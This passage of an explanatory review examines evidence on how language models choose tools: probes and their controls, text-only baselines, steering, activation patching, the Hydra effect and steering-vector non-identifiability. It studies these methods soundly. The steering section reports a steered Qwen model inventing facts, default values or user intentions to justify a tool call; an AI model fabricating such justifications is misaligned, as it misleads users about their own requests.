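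The probe scored 8–25% when trained on shuffled labels, and the first version concludes from this that it "is not memorizing". It very probably was memorising its training calls, since it had thousands of weights per tool and at most a couple of hundred calls to fit. Its score was low because memorising shuffled labels doesn't help it classify new calls. The first version also reports that the right tool was among the probe's top five guesses 96–100% of the time, but two of the models have only five labels, so their figure is 100% whatever the probe does.

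The accuracies are rough because each comes from only 24 to 59 test calls. The probe on Qwen 3 4B got 17 of 24 calls right (71%), which is compatible with a true accuracy between about 51% and 85%. Even 51% is well above 38%, so the sample is large enough to show that the probe works, but not to compare models.

A bigger concern is that the test calls may not be independent of the training calls. The runs covered 20 tasks per model, and the 80/20 split balanced the tools but did not keep conversations together, so calls from one conversation could land in both sets. A model that looks up several reservations for one customer calls the same tool several times after nearly the same text, so a probe could predict the tool by recognising the conversation. A control like Hewitt and Liang's would give each conversation one random label and check whether a probe trained on those labels can predict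 them for held-out calls.

The 14 airline tools also don't hold the topic completely fixed, because three of them are generic: a calculator, a tool for thinking and one for transferring the customer to a human agent. Telling a calculation from a booking requires little knowledge of airline tools.

A second probe used three movie tools from BFCL, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which contains real user requests. One tool buys tickets and the other two find films. The probe scored 100% on all four models, but on only 13 test requests. A probe with a true accuracy of 77% could get all 13 right with a little luck. BFCL also supplies a short list of tools with each request, and that list may hint at the answer. Wu and colleagues treat this result as a small consistency check.

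### Anonymous names

The airline probe might still be detecting a tool's name. The names appear in the prompt and in the record of earlier calls, and the state just before a call could contain little more than the next word. To test this, Wu and colleagues replayed every conversation under two sets of anonymous names. In the first, the 14 tools became act_A to act_N in alphabetical order. In the second, they shifted the names by seven places, so the tool that had been act_A became act_H. They changed the names in both the tool list and the conversation but left descriptions and parameters unchanged.

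They then trained a probe under one scheme and tested it under the other, on calls it had not seen under either. A probe that had learned "this state leads to act_A" would predict the wrong tool under the other scheme. Accuracy was 57–89% across schemes and 51–89% within one scheme, and on average it was about one point higher across schemes, so the probe does not depend on the particular string.

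But the customer's words were the same in both replays, so a probe that had learned to recognise when a customer wants to cancel a booking would transfer from one scheme to the other just as well. The test rules out the tool's name as an explanation, but it doesn't rule out the meaning of the request.

### What the text alone predicts

Requests to book and requests to cancel differ in meaning even when both concern the same airline. In the toy model, holding topic at zero isolates choice only because nothing else is left. If we add a fourth coordinate that records whether the customer wants to book or cancel, a probe trained within the topic can reach perfect accuracy using that coordinate alone, even if the model does not use it to pick a tool. Any topic can be divided into narrower topics, down to the individual request.

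A text-only baseline measures how well a separate program can predict the same label from the words of the request, without access to the language model's states. Wu and colleagues did not report one for the airline probe. In another airline test, they compared newly written requests with tool vectors and identified the correct tool out of nine 86–94% of the time, depending on the model and layer. They note that this result leaves open whether the hidden state adds anything to the text.

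They did run text-only baselines on two other benchmarks. There they used a cosine readout, which is simpler than a trained probe and picks the tool whose vector makes the smallest angle with the state. On BFCL, the readout found the right tool for 53–74% of requests across three instruction-tuned models. BGE-small, a small sentence encoder given only the request, found it for 81%.

This result changes how we should interpret the finding that the Gemma and Llama base models almost never wrote a correct call, even though the readout from their states was usually right.

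| Base model | Correct calls | Cosine readout |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 2% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 82% |

In the first version, Wu and colleagues suggested that pretraining already forms a representation of the right tool and that instruction tuning connects it to the output. Before tuning, the information would then be readable but unused. Given the encoder's 81%, a more ordinary explanation fits equally well. The states preserve the meaning of the request, as any competent language model's should, and that meaning predicts the tool. The low rate of correct calls is also partly due to how they were measured. On the first version's outputs for Gemma 3 4B, a more lenient way of finding the tool's name raised the rate from 3% to 26%.

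The revision tests whether the base models could pick the correct tool but failed to start the call in the right format, by writing the opening of the call for them. The Gemma 1B and 4B models still named the correct tool in at most 2% of cases. A Qwen 3 4B base model went from 58% to 80%, so the failure is specific to certain models rather than a general feature of pretraining.

Even so, the cosine readout can identify the right tool at an earlier layer than the output weights can. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to a state from an earlier layer, to see which token the model would favour if it stopped there. At one middle layer of the Qwen base model, the logit lens identified the right tool for 30% of requests, about chance, while the cosine readout identified it for 59%. At the last layer, both reached 62%. The information that predicts the tool at the middle layer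 is therefore not yet a preference for the first word of the tool's name, though it could still be the request's meaning.

MetaTool is a harder benchmark, with ten similar tools per request. Over 995 requests, the encoder picked the right tool 75% of the time. The last-layer readout reached 77% on Llama 3.1 8B, 72% on Gemma 3 4B and 43% on Qwen 3 4B, so the encoder, which uses only the text, beat the hidden-state readout on two of the three models. On the 330 requests where the closest tool description belonged to the wrong tool, the encoder scored 52% and none of the readouts did better.

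### Predicting the model's mistakes

These scores are for predicting the tool the request needs, not the tool the model is about to call. Someone reading the text has little reason to expect a given model's errors, so cases where the model calls the wrong tool are a fairer test of whether its hidden state contains information about its own choice.

| Model | Wrong calls on MetaTool | Named by the readout | Named by the text encoder | Named by the closest description |
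|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 274 | 156 | 73 | 106 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 227 | 104 | 67 | 97 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 282 | 62 | 67 | 104 |

On Gemma, the readout predicted more than twice as many wrong calls as the encoder. Llama's states, read in the same way, predicted 94 of Gemma's wrong calls, so much of the information is specific to Gemma. The result for Llama is weaker, because the closest description and Gemma's states both did nearly as well as Llama's own readout. Qwen's readout did worse than either text-based method. After seeing these results, Wu and colleagues tried reading the states at a middle layer, with the opening of the answer already in the prompt. Qwen's states then predicted 143 of 281 wrong calls, against 102 for the closest description. Where the states are read therefore matters, but this setting was found after the first results and needs a new test.

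Changing the order of the tool list separates the model's choice from the request more directly. Wu and colleagues ran each MetaTool request under two orders of the same ten tools and kept the cases in which the model's answer changed. Suppose the model answers A under the first order and B under the second. A predictor given only the request and the set of tools must make the same prediction both times. If it predicts A, it matches the answer from the same order once and the answer from the other order once. Any such predictor therefore matches same-order and other-order answers equally often.

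On Gemma 3 4B, the last-layer readout matched the answer from its own tool order 172 times and the answer from the other order 75 times. It also passed a check, fixed in advance, on cases where the tools' positions in the list favoured the other answer (57 against 31). This is better evidence than the airline probe that the state contains more than the request. The results were unclear on Qwen 3 4B (76 against 76) and Llama 3.1 8B (92 against 80). When the prompt included the opening of the answer, Qwen passed at a middle layer and Llama still failed, but the researchers chose that readout after seeing the first results.

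They also tested what happens when the right tool is missing. For each of the 15 tools on their main list, they ran a request that called for it, once with the full list and once with that tool removed, and compared the model's state in each run with the vectors of the other 14 tools. In 35 cases across the three models, the model named a replacement from the list. At the last layer, only one of the two states pointed to that replacement in 21 cases, and in 18 of those it was the state from the run without the tool. At the middle layers, this was true in 10 of 12 such cases.

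The request was identical before and after, so the state must also depend on the list. It is less certain that the state holds a decision. The state might be similar whether the model has only read "search" in the list or has already chosen it, and the same doubt applies to Gemma's 172 against 75. A model could interpret the request differently when the tools are reordered and choose only later, and neither experiment can distinguish that interpretation from a choice.

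### A better airline test

In the first version of their paper, Wu and colleagues mistakenly called the airline probe interventional evidence. Probing does not change any of the model's states, and the probe would score the same if every later layer ignored the information it reads. The revision calls the evidence correlational. As evidence that the model uses the information, the probe therefore ranks with PCA and below steering and patching, which edit states.

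The airline probe is still better evidence than PCA of what the states contain, because k90 could not distinguish tool requests from unrelated questions. The probe predicts particular tools and was tested on calls left out of its training. If the states held only the general subject, its accuracy would have been close to the share of calls that used the most frequent tool. The test does not rule out the narrower possibilities that the probe relies on the customer's particular request, the preceding calls or the identity of the conversation.

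All of these can be tested without intervening on the model. Each conversation should be entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. A text-only classifier should receive everything the model has read up to the call, including the tool list and the results of earlier calls, because a baseline given only the latest message would be too easy to beat. Even a rule that predicts the next tool from the previous one might do well, since a customer who has just heard the flight options is likely to book one.

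Average accuracy over ordinary conversations would still hide the informative cases, in which the wording suggests one tool and the model calls another. *Structured but Silent* (2026) shows how to look for them. Its probes use Llama 3.1 8B's internal states to predict what kinds of capability a request demands, and the test includes 220 requests with misleading wording. For 79% of these requests, the probes were right about the aspect that the wording disguised, compared with about 62% for three text-only methods, including one based on sentence embeddings. For the airline tools, a suitable request might come from a customer who complains at length about a cancelled flight and then asks to book a new one.

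## Interventions as evidence, through steering and activation patching

Even a perfect airline probe would not show whether the model uses the information the probe reads. To find out, researchers change the state and continue running the model from there. If the call depends on the state, some change to the state should alter the call.

The reasoning is familiar from outside AI. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one, because low air pressure causes both the needle's fall and the storm. Some philosophers explain causation through this difference between predicting an effect and producing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses James Woodward's 2003 version, in which X causes Y, roughly, if some intervention on X would change Y. The intervention must override whatever normally sets X, and it may affect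 Y only through X. Pushing the needle by hand meets both conditions but doesn't bring on a storm, so the needle's position isn't a cause of the storm.

Language models suit this kind of test unusually well, because a researcher can set any number in a hidden state, keep the prompt and weights fixed, and compare the two runs. The hard part is defining X. The conditions are easy to meet if X is the state at one layer and token, since the edit can reach the output only through that state. But if X is the choice of tool, an edit that also changes the topic violates them, and it remains unclear which concept the direction carries.

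### How interpretability took up the idea

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues borrowed a method for measuring how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. They applied it to neurons and attention heads, which sit between a model's input and output, to find components that convey gender bias.

Geiger and colleagues require stronger evidence in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). They start with a hypothesis about the algorithm, such as that the model first selects the tool a request needs and then writes the tool's name. An interchange intervention takes the model's state from one input and swaps it into a run on another, and the hypothesis has to predict the result. If the state from a search request encodes "search", swapping it into a weather request should produce a search call. Interchange intervention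 accuracy is the share of swaps whose results match the prediction. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the hypothesis is an exact abstraction of the network at 100% accuracy and an approximate one below that.

Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, turn to interventions because probes often find features that make no causal difference to the model. Their own results include an example. They studied LLaVA-Next, a model that answers questions about images, and found that linear probes could identify the subject of an image from its states at layers throughout the model. Steering the same states worked best in the early and middle layers and lost force later on. When they set all the image states to zero, the model's descriptions fell apart if they did it early, and hardly changed if they did it after layer 12. Late in the network,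 the probes were apparently reading information that the model had already passed on to the text tokens and no longer needed where it was. (The zeroing test scored only how coherent the descriptions were, so a fluent description of the wrong thing would have passed.)

### Steering a tool call

In Wu and colleagues' main experiment, the prompt contains the tool list, the request and the opening of a tool call, up to the quotation mark before the tool's name, so the model writes the name next. The researchers build each tool vector by averaging the last layer's state at the final prompt token over two example requests, and test on a held-out third request. They edit the state once, at that layer and token, with h′ = h + 0.7 (search vector − weather vector), and let the model write the rest.

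In the toy model, adding 0.7 × (6, 2, 0) to the weather state (−3, −1, 0) gives (1.2, 0.4, 0). This raises the 2 × choice + name score from −2 to 0.8 and switches the call to search.

At a strength of 1, the new state would be (3, 1, 0), which is the search state. Steering and patching are the same operation at this strength if each tool vector comes from a single request, rather than an average over several, and the researcher steers the same weather request that supplied the weather vector.

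The revision counts a switch only when the model writes the target's full name, a stricter rule than the first version used. The table covers the eight instruction-tuned models with at least 4 billion parameters. The last two columns show results for the same requests without steering.

| Model | Switched to target (of 210) | Share | Named target anyway | Named the requested tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
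| Gemma 3 4B | 118 | 56% | 1 | 196 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 154 | 73% | 0 | 210 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 163 | 78% | 0 | 210 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 149 | 71% | 3 | 168 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 161 | 77% | 0 | 196 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 163 | 78% | 0 | 210 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 153 | 73% | 2 | 182 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 126 | 60% | 0 | 210 |

The best models come close to the maximum possible with this procedure. An edit at the last layer can affect only the first token of the answer, and four of the 15 tool names begin with "get", so the procedure can succeed on at most about 165 of the 210 pairs.

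In another respect, the figures are probably too high. Wu and colleagues wrote three requests per tool and held out the third. In a rerun of that setup, Gemma 3 4B switched on 119 of the 210 pairs, but it switched on only 104 when the second request was held out and 80 (38%) when the first was. The two example requests also happened to produce more switches than the alternatives tested. When the researchers drew two at random from a pool of eight per tool, Gemma switched on 91 to 100 pairs, and using all eight gave 103. The 210 pairs also reuse the same 15 requests and 15 targets, so they provide less evidence than 210 independent trials would. Accounting for this reuse widens the 95% interval for Gemma 3 4B from 49–63% to 35–77%.

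Requests written to fit a tool are also easier than most, so the researchers ran a harder test. They took three lists of real APIs and had an AI assistant write five newly worded requests per tool from only the tools' names and parameters, then fixed the requests before running any trials. Steering reached the target on 31–53% of trials across the eight models, on average three percentage points lower than with requests that were also used to compute the tool vectors. They also tested three of the models on MetaTool's third-party requests and on single tool calls within stored customer-service conversations.

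| Test | Trials | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wordings, real APIs | 450 | 139 | 230 | 201 | 1–7 |
| MetaTool | 995 | 639 | 672 | 632 | 32–38 |
| Stored conversations | 1,138 | 369 | 490 | 354 | 0–2 |

On MetaTool, steering reached the target 64–68% of the time. The rate was 67–84% for the third of tool pairs with the least similar vectors and 47–57% for the third with the most similar vectors. Steering in a middle layer worked less often, in 429 to 517 of the 995 cases (43–52%).

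### What each control excludes

The unsteered runs show whether the model would have named the target anyway. They matter most for weak models, which often name the wrong tool without steering. The smallest Gemma model names the target on 14 of the 210 pairs both with and without steering, so steering has no effect. The eight larger models name the target under steering on 56–78% of all pairs, and on 58–78% of the pairs where the unsteered model named the right tool.

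Holding out the test request keeps its individual features out of its tool's vector. Otherwise, subtracting the vector would remove some of those features along with what all weather requests share, and the edit might work only on that request.

Steering with random vectors of the same length tests whether any push of that size would change the model's choice. At every layer tested, random vectors switched at most three of the 210 pairs, about as many as no edit at all. On MetaTool, also, 3–4% of calls name the target without steering, and about as many do with a random vector.

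The random-vector control is easy to pass because random vectors in a space this large are nearly perpendicular to any given direction. A random push moves the state only about 2% of the push's length along whatever direction the later layers respond to. It would therefore fail to reproduce the steering effect whether the steering direction worked by changing the tool choice, changing the topic, or raising the score of the tool's name. The control rules out only the explanation that the effect comes from general disturbance.

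The main experiment is stronger evidence that the effect is specific. For each request, the researchers steered the model toward each of the 14 other tools, and they counted a trial as a success only if the model named the target tool. If steering merely disrupted the original choice, the model might have switched to some default tool, but it could not have chosen many different tools for the same request depending on which vector was added.

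These rates measure control over the tool name in the call, not whether the model chooses well, because most of the targets don't suit the request. Wu and colleagues also tried steering toward the right tool on MetaTool requests that the model had got wrong. This worked on 122 of 279 requests for Gemma, 133 of 280 for Qwen and 125 of 249 for Llama. Steering the same requests toward a random third tool worked more often (176, 171 and 143). A likely reason is that models confuse tools with similar vectors, and those tools are also the hardest to switch between.

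### Steering whether to call a tool at all

An intervention has more time to take effect in a model that reasons before it acts. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied two such models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which write out a chain of thought and then either call a tool or answer directly. They asked whether the decision to call a tool is present before the reasoning starts.

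They first trained a linear probe on the state just before the first reasoning token. On two benchmarks, When2Call and a set built from BFCL, its AUROC was above 0.90 for both models and above 0.95 in three of the four model-benchmark pairs. The probe did worse shortly after the reasoning began and was nearly perfect by the end. Its predictions before and after the reasoning agreed more than 80% of the time.

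They then averaged the states that preceded a call, subtracted the average of the states that didn't, and added or subtracted multiples of the difference. Each figure below is the percentage of 100 held-out examples on which the model changed its decision at the greatest strength they used.

| Model and benchmark | From no call to call | From call to no call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 62% | 49% |
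| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 53% | 26% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 21% | 11% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 79% | 58% |

Their control is better than a random vector. They took a direction for a different yes-or-no distinction, true versus false in a set of logic problems, and added it in the same way. It had a similar length and came from the model's own states, but adding it changed no decisions. This also makes it unlikely that the flips in the table come from chance variation between runs.

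The steering result is weaker evidence for the claim about timing. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed the direction from states before the reasoning, but they added it both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote. A flip might come from the change to the early state, or from hundreds of small changes during the reasoning that followed. Editing only the last state before the reasoning, as Wu and colleagues edit only the last prompt token, would distinguish these explanations.

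It is also unclear what the direction represents. One user wrote "play baby Shark" to Qwen when its only tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen replied that it could not play songs. With steering, it treated the volume control as a play button in its reasoning and set the volume to 100. The direction may encode an intention to call a tool, or it may equally encode a judgement that the tool fits, since requests that lead to a call usually come with a suitable tool and enough information to use it. We would expect the steered reasoning in either case. Two other language models, acting as judges, agreed on how to classify 58 of the When2Call cases in which steering switched Qwen to calling a tool. In 53 of those, they found that the reasoning had invented facts, default values or user intentions to justify the call.

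### How activation patching works

Steering uses an average, and the state it produces may not match any request the model has ever received. Activation patching instead copies a state, or one component's contribution to it, from an actual run. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates this with two prompts and three runs. In the first run, the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher saves the states. In the second, it continues "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the researcher overwrites the state at one layer and token with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves toward "Paris", that state was sufficient to cause the change in this context.

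Researchers usually call one of the two prompts clean and the other corrupt, and measure the result with a recovery score. Suppose the clean prompt is a weather request and the corrupt one a search request, and let g be the logit gap between the two tools' first tokens, positive when the weather tool is ahead. If the researcher copies part of the search run into the weather run,

recovery = (g_patched − g_clean) / (g_corrupt − g_clean).

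A recovery of 0 means that the patch left the gap unchanged, and 1 means that the gap equals the one in the search run. For example, if g is 6 in the weather run, −4 in the search run and 2 after the patch, recovery is (2 − 6)/(−4 − 6) = 0.4. The model still calls the weather tool because g is above zero. A component can therefore account for a good part of the gap without being able to switch the call.

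Two rows of the toy model's table show patches of this kind. Copying topic from the search state into the weather state gives a recovery of 0, and copying choice gives a recovery of 1. Patching can therefore distinguish the two coordinates, which PCA and an ordinary probe could not do, but only if the researcher already knows which coordinates to copy.

The result of activation patching can depend on the direction of copying. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguish denoising, which copies clean states into the corrupt run to see what restores a behaviour, from noising, which copies corrupt states into the clean run to see what breaks it. Suppose a model calls search only if one head detects a factual question and another head finds a search tool on the list. Copying one head's output from a search run into a run where both conditions fail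 changes nothing, because the other condition still fails. But replacing either head's output in the search run with its output from the failed run stops the call. If either head were enough by itself, copying one clean output into the failed run would restore the call, and copying one corrupt output into the search run would not stop it. An experimenter who copies in only one direction can therefore overlook a component that matters. For the same reason, *PatchLens* goes too far in explaining that, if a patch leaves the output unchanged, the information was encoded elsewhere.

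The choice of prompts matters as much, since patching traces only what differs between them. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, one prompt is a question about which country Angela Merkel leads, and the other is the same question about Joe Biden. Patching can find components that process the person, but not those that encode the need for a country as the answer, because both questions call for one. Likewise, patching between a weather request and a search request will miss components involved in making any tool call. It will find components that respond to the difference in tool or the difference in topic.

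Some early experiments added random noise to the first prompt's word vectors instead of using a second prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda report that Zhang and Nanda, in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), found this method to be highly sensitive to the amount of noise. With slightly less noise than the original experiments used, the model could still give the right answer, leaving nothing for a patch to restore. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using a second real prompt instead.

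### Where the tool choice appears

Wu and colleagues patched the whole state at the last prompt token, one layer at a time, between pairs of requests that call different tools. Comparing the results with the number of pairs for which steering switched the tool call at the same layers shows how closely the two interventions agree.

| Layer | Gap recovered by patching | Pairs switched by steering (of 210) |
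|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 13 | −2% | 1 |
| Layer 16 | 31% | 5 |
| Layer 20 | 76% | 92 |
| Layer 26 | 90% | 118 |
| Layer 33 (last) | 100% | 119 |
| Qwen 3 4B, layer 18 | 2% | 4 |
| Layer 21 | 14% | 8 |
| Layer 24 | 70% | 125 |
| Layer 28 | 83% | 145 |
| Layer 35 (last) | 100% | 150 |

The 100% at the last layer is guaranteed, because the scores for the next token depend only on the last token's state there. The steep rise in the middle is more informative. Before it, the last token's state contains almost nothing that distinguishes the two requests. The request comes earlier in the prompt, so the rise marks where attention has brought the last token information that matters for the call. The choice itself may be determined somewhere else in the model.

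Patching smaller parts supports this account. Using 16 pairs of requests per model, the researchers replaced the output of one layer's attention heads or its feed-forward network at chosen tokens. The feed-forward network, also called an MLP, is the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Replacing the attention output at the last prompt token recovered 0.44 of the gap at Gemma's layer 23 and 0.41 at Qwen's layer 24, while replacing the feed-forward output at the same places recovered 0.02 and 0.03.

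In a separate experiment, they patched every head and every feed-forward layer individually, averaging over ten pairs of tools. On Gemma, two heads in layer 17 had the largest effects. This is puzzling because layer 17's attention as a whole recovered only 0.11 of the gap in the other experiment. The results may differ because the single-head experiment measured how much the original tool's score changed, without subtracting the other tool's score. By that measure, a head that raises or lowers every tool's score together would have a large effect, even if it had little influence on which tool the model chooses. The two heads clearly affect the score of the tool's name, but the evidence that they help select the tool is weaker.

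### When patching misleads

The study's highest recovery, 0.99 of the gap, came from replacing either the attention output or the feed-forward output of Qwen's first layer at every token where the requests differ. This result is among the study's least informative because the states at that depth contain little beyond the words themselves. The patch nearly replaces one request with the other, so the model calls the other tool, as it would if someone had typed the other request. Wu and colleagues treat the figure as an upper bound and conclude that it cannot show where the model chooses the tool. Patching Gemma's first layer had a more selective effect, recovering 0.34 of the gap with the feed-forward output and 0.01 with the attention output.

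A negative recovery can occur even when a component does not specifically work against the search tool. Replacing the feed-forward output of the last layer at the last prompt token with its value from the search run gave a recovery of −0.24 on both models, meaning the patch made the weather tool more likely. This happened because the layer lowers the score of whichever tool is ahead. Suppose it takes 2 points off the leader. In the weather run, g goes from 10 before the layer to 8 after it, and in the search run it goes from −10 to −8. The layer therefore adds 2 to g in the search run. Copying that contribution into the weather run gives 10 + 2 = 12 instead of 8, so recovery is (12 − 8)/(−8 − 8) = −0.25.

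Wu and colleagues checked this on runs without a patch. The layer's output narrowed the gap between the winning and losing tool in 27 of 32 runs on Gemma and in 30 of 32 on Qwen. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) had found the same pattern in factual recall, where late feed-forward layers lower the score of the most likely token. So a negative recovery can come from a component that responds quite reliably to the tool choice, but only after other components have made one tool more likely than the other.

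Summing effects by component type also exaggerates attention's role in tool choice, because both models have many more attention heads than feed-forward layers. Gemma has 272 heads and 34 feed-forward layers, and Qwen has 1,152 and 36. Heads account for 80% of the summed effect of all components on Gemma and 88% on Qwen, even though the average feed-forward layer has about twice the effect of the average head on Gemma and four times on Qwen. It is fairer to compare equal numbers of the strongest components. On Gemma, the top five heads together have 2.4 times the effect of the top five feed-forward layers, while on Qwen the two groups are level. Sums also count some influence twice, because patching an early head changes the output of every later component that reads from it.

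Disabling part of a network can understate that part's role as well as overstate it, because other parts may compensate. McGrath and colleagues disabled single attention layers during factual recall and found that another layer often compensated, which they called the Hydra effect. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have made them robust to damage. Researchers found something similar in GPT-2 small, among the attention heads that complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". When they disabled a head that copies the name, a backup head took over, though it had previously contributed little.

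Heimersheim and Nanda say that the rest of the model made up for about 70% of the lost effect in the Hydra experiments. At that rate, a head that adds one point to the right answer's score would seem to add only 0.3. They think the remaining effect is usually large enough to notice, but in a scan of more than a thousand heads, a threefold reduction could easily make a modest contributor look irrelevant. So a large effect from a single patch is stronger evidence that a component matters than a small effect is evidence that it doesn't.

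Compensation is one case of a general problem, which is that a component's effect may depend on what the others are doing. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show why patching one component at a time generally cannot detect this. Suppose that head B normally copies the output of an earlier head A, that both outputs are 0 in the clean run, and that two hypotheses are on the table:

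output = A + B, or output = A + B + 5A(B − A).

If we patch A to 1, B recomputes to 1, and both hypotheses predict 2. If we patch only B to 1, A stays at 0, and both predict 1. Patching one variable alone can't distinguish the hypotheses, because it always leaves A at 0 or B equal to A. To distinguish them, we have to set A to 1 while holding B at 0, in which case the first hypothesis predicts 1 and the second predicts −4.

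In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, Kadu and colleagues compared patching one component with patching two at once. In 171 of the runs, the states from joint patches were more than ten times as sensitive to an interaction of this kind. They then looked for one directly in GPT-2's name-copying circuit. When they held the output of a name-copying head fixed, changing an earlier head that feeds it altered the later head's effect by a median of only 2.6%, so the single-patch results could be trusted in that circuit. In Gemma, the heads at layer 17 may feed the attention at layer 23 in the same way, and we cannot tell from their separate scores whether the effect of one depends on the other.

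## Why an effect on behaviour may not identify a concept

An intervention can show that one change to a hidden state switches the tool call, but other changes might switch it too. In the toy model, steering the weather state at a strength of 0.7 adds (4.2, 1.4, 0) and gives a decision score (2 × choice + name score) of 0.8. Adding (0, 1.4, 0) or (0, 0, 2.8) instead gives the same score. Someone who sees only the calls can't tell whether the edit changed mostly the topic, only the choice or only the name score.

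Infinitely many edits are equivalent, because any vector (t, c, n) with 2c + n = 2.8 gives 0.8, whatever t is. For example, (−4.2, 1.4, 0) switches the call to search while moving the topic further from search. Its cosine with (4.2, 1.4, 0) is −0.8, so two edits can point in nearly opposite directions and have the same effect.

In real models, even more vectors could produce the same behaviour. Four of the 15 tools in the main list have names that begin with "get", so the list has only 12 different first tokens. At the last layer, at most 11 directions in the hidden state determine which of the 12 scores highest. A researcher who checks only which of these tokens leads would miss any change along the other 2,549 dimensions of a state in Gemma 3 4B. A sceptic can therefore accept that steering switches tool calls but deny that this shows which vector is the concept.

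### The null-space argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, turn this doubt into a proposition. They call a steering vector identifiable if no other vector, apart from rescaled copies, produces the same outputs on every prompt and at every strength. Their argument starts from a linear approximation that holds for small edits:

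o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv.

Here o is the list of token scores, and the matrix J, the Jacobian, gives the rate at which each score changes with each coordinate of the state. The null space of J is the set of vectors v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0. Adding such a vector to v does not change the approximate output, because J(v + v₀) = Jv. The same holds for any multiple of a nonzero v₀, so infinitely many vectors have the same approximate effect as v. In the toy model, with the decision score as the only output, J is the single row (0, 2, 1), and its null space contains (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, −2).

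The proposition explicitly assumes that the network is smooth enough for the approximation, that the prompts vary enough for different levels of a trait to produce distinguishable states, and that J has rank at least 1, so that steering can have some effect. These assumptions don't guarantee that the null space of J contains anything except zero. J has one row per vocabulary token, and a vocabulary has many more tokens than a state has dimensions, so J could have full rank, in which case every change to the state would change some score. Venkatesh and Kurapath answer that the effective rank is often lower, meaning that some directions affect the scores very little. That supports approximate equivalence, which may be all that matters in practice but is weaker than what the proposition states.

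A second gap in the proof is that J differs from prompt to prompt, while the definition requires equivalence on all prompts. A vector v₀ that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. The proof therefore works only if some direction lies in the null space of J for every prompt, and it doesn't show that such a direction exists.

To estimate the size of the null space, Venkatesh and Kurapath recorded states for 200 prompts and counted the directions with noticeable variance. They found 57–63 out of 4,096 on Llama 3.1 8B and 116–139 out of 2,048 on Qwen 2.5 3B, and they treat the remaining directions as inert. But 200 points vary along at most 199 directions, so more than 95% of Llama's dimensions would have shown no variance regardless of the null space's size. The count also measures which directions states vary along, while the argument is about which changes affect the output.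 In the toy model, name score is the same in both tool vectors but still affects the call. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that the directions without noticeable variance are the same as those that don't affect the output.

### How equivalent are the vectors?

Their experiments cover five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they averaged the differences between states from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts to get a steering vector v for the middle layer. They then added a random unit vector perpendicular to v and compared the resulting text with text steered by v alone, on 100 held-out prompts. Separate classifier models scored the text for each trait. They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible.

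With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.12 on Llama and 0.13 on Qwen. Chance would produce about 0.11 if the two sets of outputs were independent samples, so the random vectors made hardly any detectable difference. In a larger test with 50 random vectors per trait, three of the ten averages exceeded 0.2, and the highest was 0.29.

This shows that v isn't the only vector that works, but it is weaker evidence about how the model represents formality, because a random vector barely moves the state along any particular direction. Even if the model read formality from exactly one direction, adding a random vector to v would leave its effect almost unchanged. The toy model's decision score, for example, responds to a single direction, (0, 2, 1), which a researcher could find by pushing each coordinate separately. Behaviour can thus identify the direction that the output responds to, but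 not which of the many vectors that move the state along that direction is the concept. The direction (0, 2, 1) is itself a mixture of choice and name score.

A comparison of raw token scores gives a different impression of how equivalent the vectors are. A perpendicular vector as long as v changed the next-token scores by 85–105% as much as v itself had on Qwen, and by 54–84% as much on Llama. A vector in the null space would have changed them by 0%. (Part of the change could be a uniform shift in all the scores, which would leave the probabilities alone.)

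Venkatesh and Kurapath count this result in their favour, because replacing v with a random vector changed the scores even more. But the replacement removes v as well as adding a random vector, so it should cause a larger change whether or not there is a null space. For formality on Llama, v moved the scores by 119 and the perpendicular vector moved them by 64. If these effects are at right angles, the replacement should move the scores by √(119² + 64²) ≈ 135, close to the measured 137. A formality classifier therefore detects no difference between the steered texts, although the models' predictions differ considerably.

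Extracting the vector as the first principal component of the states gave similar results. Its cosine with v was between −0.54 and 0.32, yet d was at most 0.25. For sentiment on Llama, the cosine was −0.54 and d was 0.19. The toy model shows that such a pair of vectors is possible, but two vectors that hardly affected sentiment would also produce matching text. Comparing the text from each vector with unsteered text could rule this out.

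The tests on varied prompts are the least favourable to the thesis. Venkatesh and Kurapath report no breakdown on new topics and genres, but on ordinary prompts, like those used to derive v, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to noisy classifiers, but noise in the scores should usually shrink d, because the spread of the scores is its denominator. A d of 0.7 therefore seems to show that the added vector had an effect.

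### Four ways to point from one tool to another

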